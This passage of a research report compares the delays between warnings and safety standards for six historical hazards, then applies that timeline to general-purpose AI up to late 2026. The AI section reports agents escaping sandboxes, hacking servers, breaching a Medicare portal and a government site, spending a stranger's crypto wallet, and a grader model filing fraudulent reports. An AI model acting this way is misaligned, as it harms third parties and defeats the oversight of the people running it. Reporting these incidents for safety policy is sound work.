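
Electric lighting had both the fastest and the slowest safety standards of the six cases. New York's insurers wrote rules to prevent wiring fires less than three years after the Willimantic mill installed its Brush lights. The American wiring code did not require a grounded socket anywhere in a house until 1947, 68 years after that installation.

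| Case | First sale | First warning | First voluntary standard | Mass adoption | First numerical limit | First binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fire | 1879 | 1881 | 1881 | about 1925 | 1882 (Britain) | by 1896 (Pittsburgh, Massachusetts) |
| Electric shock at home | 1879 | 1882 | 1947 | about 1925 | 1971 | no single date |
| Medical X-rays | 1896 | 1896 | 1913 (Germany) | about 1900 | 1934 | 1961 (Britain) |
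| Radium paint | 1913 | 1924 | 1929 | about 1920 | 1941 | 2005 (US federal) |
| Radium tonics | 1914 | 1924 | 1932 | not reached | none | 1938 |
| Shoe-shop X-rays | 1920 | 1896 | 1946 | 1930s | 1946 | 1948 (New York State) |

Some of these dates are debatable. The table dates the first standard on electric shock to 1947 because that year's rule was meant to stop a faulty appliance from electrocuting its owner. Three of the British engineers' rules of 1882 also concerned danger to people, and counting them would move the date back 65 years. For radium paint, the table uses the date of the US Department of Labor's 1929 guidelines, though fuller advice followed in 1933. For tonics it uses 1932, when the American Medical Association withdrew its approval, which is only loosely a standard. Shoe-fitting machines used X-rays, which had burned people in 1896, so the warning came 24 years before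 the first machine was sold.

The next table gives the intervals in years. A minus sign means that the second event came first.

| Case | Sale to warning | Warning to standard | Sale to standard | Mass adoption to standard | Warning to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fire | 2 | 0 | 2 | −44 | 15 at most |
| Electric shock at home | 3 | 65 | 68 | 22 | – |
| Medical X-rays | 0 | 17 | 17 | 13 | 65 |
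| Radium paint | 11 | 5 | 16 | 9 | 81 |
| Radium tonics | 10 | 8 | 18 | – | 14 |
| Shoe-shop X-rays | −24 | 50 | 26 | about 11 | 52 |

Fire had the shortest delay on almost every measure, but the order of the others depends heavily on which events are compared. Radium paint had the second-shortest delay of six from warning to written advice, but the longest of the five dated cases from warning to binding rule. Radium tonics were fourth-shortest from sale to standard but shortest from warning to binding rule, because the 1938 drug law covered them along with every other medicine. Shoe machines had the second-longest delay from sale to standard. But their first standard included a numerical limit, so their delay from sale to numerical limit was the second-shortest, after fire, at 26 years, compared with 28 for radium paint and 38 for medical X-rays.

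### Seven possible triggers

The table below shows which triggers were present before each case's first standard. "No" means only that the histories of the case show no sign of the trigger.

| Trigger | Fire, 1881 | Shock, 1947 | Medical X-rays, 1913 | Radium paint, 1929 | Radium tonics, 1932 | Shoe shops, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, immediate harm | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
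| A payer who loses money | yes | no | feared | partly | no | no |
| Measuring instrument or unit | yes | yes | no | rough | yes | yes |
| Lawsuit | no | no | feared | yes | yes, by the government | no |
| Press attention | yes | no | feared | yes | yes | no |
| Prominent victim | no | no | within the profession | no | yes | no |
| Military need | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Standards did not consistently come sooner where harm appeared sooner. Fires, shocks and X-ray burns appeared within weeks at most, but standards followed the warnings by 0 years for fires, 65 for shocks and 17 for X-ray burns. Radium poisoning took years to appear, and written advice for the painters came five years after the first warning.

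American steamboats are a useful check from outside the six cases, because their boilers killed people by the hundred in public. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law-review article, describes three attempts to regulate steamboats. In April 1838 the Moselle's four boilers exploded together at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed a safety law that year. The law required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but did not define "safe". Local judges chose the inspectors, and many people who understood boilers were disqualified because they had a financial interest in building them. In July 1852 at least 70 people died in the wreck of the Henry Clay, which had been racing another boat on the Hudson. Congress passed a second law 33 days later that required pressure tests, a fixed number of lifeboats, and licences for pilots and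 engineers, but it left enforcement to local officials and did not forbid racing. In 1865 the Sultana, overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress did not create a central inspection service until 1871.

Public horror can lead to a law within weeks, as it did for steamboats in 1838, but it took another 33 years to create an agency that could apply the law evenly. A table of first binding rules would therefore make steamboat regulation look much faster than it was.

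Press attention fits the delays in the six cases better. It was present in the three cases with the shortest gap between warning and standard (fire, radium paint and tonics) and absent in the two with the longest (shock at home and shoe shops). The British X-ray recommendations of 1921 also fit, since they followed press reports of Ironside Bruce's death. This pattern may overstate the effect of newspapers, because reporters write about the same deaths and lawsuits that alarm officials directly. Coverage of John Feeks's death in 1889 helped to bring down New York's street wires but did not protect people from faulty appliances at home.

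Insurers lost money on every fire and could refuse to cover careless mill owners, which helps explain why the owners followed the rules. Nobody in the other cases had both that incentive and that power. U.S. Radium paid five former painters in 1928, which gave that company a reason to be careful but gave nobody power over its competitors. Press attention helps explain why people wrote rules, and radiologists may have written theirs because they feared courts and insurers.

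Lawsuits both helped and hindered safety standards. The dial painters' case led to the federal conference of 1928, but U.S. Radium had earlier cited litigation as a reason to delay the Harvard findings. The numerical limit came 13 years after the settlement.

The victim's prominence mattered in 1921, when radiologists lost Bruce, a leading colleague. Byers was more famous, but his death changed less. One difference is that Bruce's colleagues could write the rules themselves.

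Instruments and units were necessary for numerical limits but did not set them off. The wait between an adequate measurement and the limit that relied on it varied widely:

- Evans measured radium in living people accurately in 1937, and the limit came four years later.
- The roentgen dates from 1928, and the international X-ray limit came six years later.
- The shoe-machine limit also used the roentgen, but it came 18 years after the unit.
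- Dalziel began measuring the current that people can let go of in 1941, and the code first required leakage breakers 30 years later.

The table omits military need because it set off a later standard, the radium limit of 1941. It is the clearest trigger for any of the standards, since a Navy captain asked for the limit. The First World War had also brought large orders for luminous dials, but these led to more painters and no limit. By 1941, however, the armed forces were buying from an industry that was widely known to have poisoned its workers.

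Of the seven possible explanations, only the existence of a unit of measurement applies to the shoe-machine standard of 1946, and that unit had been available since 1928. Wartime fluoroscope injuries at a Californian shipyard may have drawn attention to X-rays outside hospitals, but this is a guess.

### Why fire took two years and radiation took decades

Latency explains only part of the delays. It postponed the first warning by 10 or 11 years in the two radium cases, as the first column of intervals shows. It cannot explain the 17 years between the first report of X-ray burns and the German rules, or the 50 years between that report and the shoe-machine standard.

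Who bore the loss explains more about the delays. The preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) says that the costs of preventing harm are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, while the costs of failing to prevent it are vaguer, later and spread over more people. With fire insurance, the loss was immediate and clearly allocated. When a mill burned down, the insurer knew within days how much it had lost, while the mill owner paid for the thicker wire. Shoe shops fit the usual pattern. A shop that gave up its X-ray machine would have lost a sales aid, while any cancer would have affected a stranger decades later.

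The third factor is whether injured people could prove the cause. After an electrical fire, an investigator can often find the charred wire. Dial painters had radium in their bones as evidence, but a shoe-shop customer with skin cancer had only the memory of being X-rayed. This is consistent with written advice coming sooner after the warning for radium paint than for medical X-rays, even though radium's harm took a long time to appear. In the 1890s doctors could still blame an X-ray burn on static electricity or the patient's sensitivity.

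Proof also matters to regulators. *The Genesis of the Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis* (Klos and Rentetzi, 2026) examines why the international commission on radiation gave no specific advice about pregnant women until 1965, although experimenters had found malformations in the young of irradiated animals by 1907. Alice Stewart's evidence linking X-rays in the womb to childhood cancer relied on mothers' answers to questionnaires, and critics said that grieving mothers might remember X-rays better than other mothers. In 1962, three years before the commission's advice, Brian MacMahon checked the medical records of a population of 734,243 American children and confirmed the link with leukaemia. Klos and Rentetzi conclude that disputed evidence and institutional caution, not ignorance, caused the delay. Their account also shows that a hostile medical establishment can make evidence look more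 disputed than it is, since some of Stewart's critics questioned her sanity.

Another cause of delay is the order in which evidence appears. *How the uneven and sequential production of chemical knowledge shapes chemical regulation* (Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson, 2026) argues that manufacturers usually study a substance first, to satisfy insurers, courts and licensing authorities, and that independent scientists study it after harm becomes noticeable. Manufacturers of PFAS, the chemicals in non-stick pans and firefighting foam, had evidence of harm to animals and workers in the 1960s and 1970s, but independent research grew quickly only after lawsuits in the early 2000s. The paper offers a framework and two illustrations and does not measure how common the pattern is. The dial painters' case fits the pattern well, since U.S. Radium commissioned the first industrial investigation.

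The strongest evidence against the latency explanation comes from GAO, which timed 58 standards issued by OSHA. Safety standards, which mostly deal with sudden injuries, took an average of eight and a half years, while health standards took six years and four months. If slow-acting hazards were harder to regulate, health standards should have taken longer. However, GAO starts counting when OSHA publicly begins work, by which time the latent illness has already appeared. Congress or the courts had also set a timetable for 6 of the 23 health standards but only 3 of the 35 safety standards. Those nine took 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 for the other 49, given the overall average of 93. Deadlines seem to shorten the process by nearly four years, although Congress may have set them mainly for hazards that were already easier to act on.

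### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of the social control of technology, made the best-known general argument about this problem in 1980. He argued that a society can easily control a technology while it is young, but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

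The first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control, fits these six cases poorly. Doctors had reports of X-ray burns within months, when a few hundred laboratories and clinics owned tubes and nobody's livelihood depended on shoe-fitting machines. Control would have been easy then, but no professional body wrote rules until 1913. The insurers of 1881 knew the dangers of electricity and had the power to control them from the start. Only radium fit Collingridge's description, with no published warning in the first decade of sales.

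The second half is true where the dangerous thing was expensive to replace, as with old house wiring. But dial factories could end lip-pointing and shops could give up their fluoroscopes at little cost, and both practices largely died out in the United States without a federal ban.

Collingridge drew a similar conclusion. Genus and Stirling complain that writers often cite his dilemma but ignore his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones, so that mistakes are easier to undo. He also thought people could avoid some big mistakes by learning from earlier decisions of the same kind, even before they had experience with the new technology.

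*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on environmental and safety hazards, revises the dilemma in a way that fits this history, arguing that a newly discovered way of causing harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does. When electric light was new in 1881, insurers already had long experience of fires started by sparks and hot metal in cotton mills. Radium caused harm in a way that was new to almost everyone, by lodging in the skeleton and irradiating it from within.

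Shoe-fitting machines are the exception. X-ray burns were well known by 1920, but the standard still took 26 years. The article distinguishes knowing about a risk from controlling it. It argues that civil aviation and nuclear power have had good safety records, despite risks that are hard to calculate, partly because a limited number of expert organisations run them and everyone accepts the need for strict rules. By contrast, the hazard in shoe shops was well understood but spread over thousands of small businesses that no inspector visited.

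### Studies that measure the delay

Few researchers have measured such delays across many products. *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes posted on a web forum, reported in 2013 that most research modelled lags within regulated industries and that little of it compiled data on new technologies. A reader added the example of American aviation, which took 23 years to go from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 to a federal safety law in 1926, while Britain began regulating in 1920. The trigger for the American law, which is not on the list of seven, was a request from airline promoters, who thought the public would not trust aircraft without it.

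The best data on these delays are for medicines. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) gives the dates of each product's launch, first reported adverse reaction and first withdrawal.

| Interval for withdrawn medicines | Median, all 462 | Middle half of the 462 | Median, launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
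| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 2–20 | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 1–15 | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 6–34 | 10 years |

By this measure radium tonics were slow but not exceptional. The binding rule came 14 years after the warning and 24 years after the first sale, both within the middle half. In 71% of the withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports like Blum's, so authorities often acted without waiting for a large study.

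The improvement after 1960 is probably smaller than it looks. A drug launched in 2000 cannot show a 40-year delay in data that end in 2013, so the data for recent drugs leave out the slowest withdrawals. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that faster reports of reactions did not lead to faster withdrawals. The same team's earlier study of 95 drugs linked to deaths, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, includes an extreme case. Sweden withdrew the sedative phenobarbital in 1985, 56 years after a reported death in 1929.

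The European Environment Agency asked experts on a wider range of hazards to date the early warnings and trace how people used them. Its study gives no average delay, and its cases have the same problem as the six compared here.

### Six cases that people remember

Historians write about radium dials and shoe-fitting machines because they went badly. A product whose makers agreed on good rules before the first sale injures few people and gets little attention, so the typical delay is probably shorter than these tables suggest. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, acknowledge that the agency's 2001 study included only cases where warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

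They also looked for the opposite error, where a government regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. Of 88 supposed false alarms in the literature, they accepted only four: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. This suggests that needless regulation is rare, but their test required strong evidence of no harm, and the science was unsettled in about a third of the 88. They also excluded alarms that no government acted on. Some of those may have had press attention, lawsuits and prominent victims too, and a study of what triggered regulation of real hazards would miss them. Mazur used a better method for finding what sets real hazards apart, comparing 31 true and false health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s to see what could have distinguished them at the start.

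Choosing cases at random can change the result of a comparison. Scholars who compared famous cases had disagreed about whether Europe or the United States regulates more cautiously. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, instead compiled a list of 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random and scored the caution of the two sides for every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average, but a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990. Nobody has used a random sample of this kind to study how long safety standards take.

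The six cases also overlap. Four involve radiation, Blum's 1924 report is the first warning in both radium cases, and the burns of 1896 are the first warning in both X-ray cases. Several scientists helped write more than one of the standards. With seven triggers and perhaps three independent histories (electricity, X-rays and radium), many explanations would fit equally well, and the match with press attention could be a coincidence.

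The dates also mix countries, mostly the United States and Britain. For medical X-rays, the first standard is German and the first law British, so a purely American row would look different. The mass adoption dates are the least reliable. The date for hospitals rests on Serwer's guess at the number of X-ray sets, and the date for shoe shops could be anywhere in the 1930s. Moving the shoe shop date from 1930 to 1939 cuts the delay from 16 years, longer than for medical X-rays, to 7 years, shorter than for radium paint.

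## General-purpose AI: use, incidents and standards, 2022 to December 2026

General-purpose AI had written safety rules within two months of its first mass-market product and a binding law within nine months. None of the six historical technologies had either nearly as quickly. These dates make progress on AI safety look a little better than it was, because most of the rules are about setting up a company process for managing risk, and hardly any contain a number that a model could fail to meet.

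### A billion users in under four years

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had sold software developers access to an earlier model since 2020, but ChatGPT was the first general-purpose AI product that ordinary people used in large numbers, so its release is the better date to use for the first sale.

eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 200 million in the summer of 2024. The number rose from 700 million in August 2025 to 900 million the following February, according to Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gave it as more than a billion. Growth has slowed, with about 100 million new weekly users in the six months to August against 200 million in the six months before. OpenAI had hoped to reach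 a billion by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). It was still quick. CTV News says Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, but Facebook opened in 2004 and got there in 2012, so it took more than eight.

These are OpenAI's own counts, and one person can have two accounts. The best independent check is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives 17.8% worldwide for the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3%. The figure for the second quarter was 18.8%, according to IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition. That is about a billion of the roughly 5.4 billion people of that age.

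These two measures are perhaps suspiciously close. Microsoft's estimate covers users of all products over a whole quarter, so it should be much larger than the number of people who use one product in a week. It may therefore be too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft scales up anonymised data from its own platforms to each country's population, and that coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

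Whether this counts as mass adoption depends on the population it is measured against. The test used for electric light was half of the relevant homes, and only a few countries have reached that share with AI. The United Arab Emirates is above 70% and Singapore is at 64%, but the United States is at 33%. A similar share of American homes, 35%, had electricity in 1920, some 40 years after the first sale, though wiring a house is a much larger commitment than asking a chatbot one question in three months. August 2026, when ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, is a usable but generous date for mass adoption.

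### The maker's own warning

The first warning came from the maker, OpenAI, in February 2019, almost four years before the first sale and before anyone had been hurt. OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai. It was the first widely reported death linked to a chatbot. The man's widow blamed the chatbot, which ran on a smaller model than ChatGPT's, from a different developer.

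### Agents that broke into things

By 2026 companies were using AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools and often internet access. In a May 2026 assessment, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, catalogued 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. In one, an OpenAI model crashed METR's task server and then tried to hack METR's infrastructure. In another, an Anthropic model escaped from a restricted environment onto the open internet.

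Two episodes over the summer pushed OpenAI to publish cases of misalignment in its models. In July its agents, one of them an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he saw no sign of the agents trying to mislead their users. On 4 September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the posts, and promised a reporting framework. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six reports.

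By mid-October there were 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. The AI model grading its work marked some of the resulting answers correct, which is a problem because models learn from their grades. In another case, on 26 June, an agent found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent from it to finish a task.

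The count of nineteen includes only what OpenAI found and chose to publish. The cluster in May and June may mean that the agents behaved worse then, or that OpenAI has searched those months most carefully.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case has a paper trail, because an Australian senator asked for the government's emails. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

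- **19 June:** An OpenAI agent researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then breaks into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach, after a review of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
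- **11 September:** Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the portal was vulnerable.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to email the victim, 83 days in total. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that email. On 24 September, 97 days after the breach, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems might also be affected.

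The damage seems to have been small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened public and non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, but that finding comes from the company's own review. The breach counts as a near miss, and it has already strengthened the Australian government's case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

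### Measured harm and forecast harm

The evidence of harm to ordinary users comes from lawsuits, company statistics and a few experiments. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, sued OpenAI over his death. Each suit alleges that a chatbot contributed to the death. Like Blum's report on a dial painter's jaw, the suits are warnings, but they don't establish how often such harm occurs.

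OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any service this large would attract many such conversations even if it caused no harm.

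In a four-week trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different styles of chatbot (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The people who used their chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. Four weeks is also very short compared with the time harm took to appear in the radiation cases.

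Harm from fake images is easier to establish, because the images are the evidence. In January 2026 there was an outcry because Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was undressing people in photographs at users' request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The EU added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images to a law it was already amending, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the outcry.

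Many researchers expect that more capable models could help people make biological weapons or run large cyberattacks, or could escape human control. No deaths of these kinds have been recorded, so the probabilities people quote are judgements. Cyberattacks by agents, which were a forecast a few years earlier, are becoming a recorded harm, and the Medicare breach was a small example.

### What has been written, and who can enforce it

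AI companies' safety frameworks deal mostly with forecast harms. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The frameworks describe dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take when a model gets near them. Each company can change its own framework.

The table covers the main standards and laws, including the chapter on general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act. Numbers such as 10^25 are counts of the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

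| Standard | Issued | In effect | Numerical limit? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, from NIST, the US standards agency | January 2023 | On publication | No | Nobody |
| China's interim measures for generative AI services | July 2023 | August 2023 | No, but a 2024 technical document sets pass marks | Chinese regulators |
| Company safety frameworks | From September 2023 | On publication | No common one | The company itself, and California in part since 2026 |
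| ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI | December 2023 | On publication | No | Auditors, who can refuse a certificate |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | July 2024 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No; extra duties above 10^25 operations | European Commission |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | August 2025 | No | Voluntary, but the Commission treats it as a way to comply |
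| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | No; duties above 10^26 operations | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | No; duties above a size threshold | State attorney general |
| US executive order on early access to models | June 2026 | Unclear | No | Voluntary |
| First European harmonised standard, on quality management | October 2026 | On publication | No | Voluntary |
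| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | On signature | No | Nobody |

The training thresholds trigger legal duties but do not limit which models can be sold. If a company trains one model with 5 × 10^25 operations and another with a hundred times as many, both exceed the EU threshold. The company must assess and reduce serious risks from both and report serious incidents, but both are equally legal to sell. A hospital could use the 1934 X-ray limit to decide when to send a worker home, but neither EU nor Californian law sets an equivalent limit for a model.

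The closest thing to a numerical limit is in a Chinese technical document of February 2024, which regulators use when deciding whether to register a service. It requires at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers to pass a content check. The check covers political content as well as dangerous material, so it measures compliance with censorship as well as safety. Western companies and researchers still disagree about which unit could measure a model's capability, let alone its danger.

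### Europe's postponed deadlines

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The bill had no chapter on general-purpose models until EU governments and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations. Having a bill already under way probably saved the EU several years.

The technical standards have been slower. According to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or score credit. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest are unfinished. OSHA's standards have taken longer, 93 months on average, but the EU had set its legal deadlines on the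 assumption that the European ones would be ready.

So the EU postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the first of the old deadlines. The parliamentary timeline gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives 16 June for Parliament's vote and 29 June for the governments' vote.

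Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates high-risk systems too heavily, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. People who want stricter rules could make the same complaint.

The delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it has not requested technical standards for these models, and instead points companies to the code of practice. According to the parliamentary timeline, following the code does not give a company the presumption of legal compliance that following a harmonised standard does.

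### American law and the Paris Call

California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The American wiring code got its legal force in much the same way, except that each AI company writes its own rules.

The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it targets the developer's own controls and points to a catastrophic risk. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach under this definition.

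The federal government has no general AI safety law, but it has intervened in the release of advanced models. The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used binding export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Its rules are not public, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the testing framework.

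On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's November report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, points out that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

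### The delays so far

The table uses the same events for general-purpose AI as for the six earlier cases, with start dates of February 2019 (first warning) and November 2022 (first sale).

| Interval | General-purpose AI | Shortest of the six cases |
|---|---|---|
| First sale to first voluntary standard | 2 months | 2 years (electrical fire) |
| First warning to first voluntary standard | 3 years 11 months | Under a year (electrical fire) |
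| First sale to first binding rule | 9 months (China); 2 years 8 months (EU) | 17 years at most (electrical fire) |
| First warning to first binding rule | 4½ years (China); 6½ years (EU) | 14 years (radium tonics) |
| Mass adoption to first voluntary standard | −3 years 7 months | −44 years (electrical fire) |

The two-month delay is the weakest of these figures, because NIST had been working on its framework since before ChatGPT existed and the framework covers AI of every kind. Counting instead to NIST's supplement on generative AI, published in July 2024, would make the delay 20 months, still slightly shorter than the New York insurers took. But the insurers' rules included measurements for electricians to follow. Under NIST's framework, an organisation identifies, measures and manages its risks, and decides for itself what is acceptable.

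Regulators acted even faster under existing law. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for breaking privacy rules at the end of March 2023, four months after its release, and let it return four weeks later. The Federal Trade Commission had also used existing law against radium sellers.

Several of the dated events have not yet happened for general-purpose AI. No standard sets a limit, in any unit, on the harm a general-purpose model may do. Europe's high-risk duties are a year or more away, the New York law starts in January 2027, and Australia's law does not yet exist. The last event in the sequence, the end of the dangerous practice, is hard to define for a technology with so many uses. For rogue agents, it would mean that companies stop letting insufficiently supervised models reach other people's computers. OpenAI says it has blocked its models from the live internet during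 training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. The latest of the 19 cases dates from 6 October 2026, 20 days after OpenAI published its reporting framework. In that case, a model used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

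## Which lessons carry over to general-purpose AI, and which do not

New York's fire insurers wrote their rules faster than any other body in the six cases, and several proposals for controlling AI give insurers the same job. Other proposals rely on private inspectors, a unit for measuring models, or the political opportunity that follows an accident. Each approach has a precedent among the older technologies, but some of the lessons do not carry over because AI differs from those technologies.

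### Making AI companies buy insurance

Weil (2026), a law professor, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the US government should require AI developers to carry liability insurance, which pays the people a developer harms. Insurers have good reason to estimate the risk accurately, because they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. Weil expects them to look at a model's training, its safety tests and where the company deploys it, and to charge more for whatever they cannot judge. A developer could then lower its premium by letting the insurer see more. The government would only have to set a minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers can pay, and neither requires expertise in AI.

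Weil relies partly on the history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the testing company that fire insurers backed in the 1890s. In his reading, UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he thinks this still works because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it would burn, and so wants an accurate label. But an AI agent may break into the computer systems of a company that has never dealt with the agent's developer, and the developer's customers have little reason to care.

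UL's record supports only part of this. Insurers paid for much of its early work, but a large part of its growth came after it switched to manufacturers' fees in 1917.

The insurers also had a strong reason to act. *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025) traces their interest in standards to a profitability crisis. Between 1860 and 1907, American fire insurers lost nearly $80 million on their underwriting, and the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906 erased all the underwriting profit they had made since 1860. They could also act together, because by 1875 the members of their national board collected over 90% of the country's insurance premiums.

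Trout, Dattani and Kvist make a similar case in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, using the examples of fire insurers, UL and the car-safety institute founded by American motor insurers. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for insuring AI, and Trout was a consultant to it, so all three have a commercial interest in the argument. They also credit the car institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but the institute was not founded until 1959.

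### Why cyber insurance did not make computers safer

American officials had similar hopes for insurance against hacking. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market, expecting insurers to find out which precautions were effective and reward customers who took them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, report that the market grew but insurers did not do as expected.

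Insurers mostly sent out questionnaires and did not inspect their customers' systems. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it was switched off on some old accounts. Because insurers learned so little from the answers, most set prices by revenue and industry. Two hospitals with the same revenue would pay about the same premium even if one spent $2 million a year on security and the other almost nothing, so the careful hospital would get no reward from its insurer.

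Insurers also had a reason to avoid collecting detailed records of break-ins, because people suing their customers might obtain them. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then surprised insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, which is even harder to inspect, and would prefer governments to require incident reports, tests and audits from the start.

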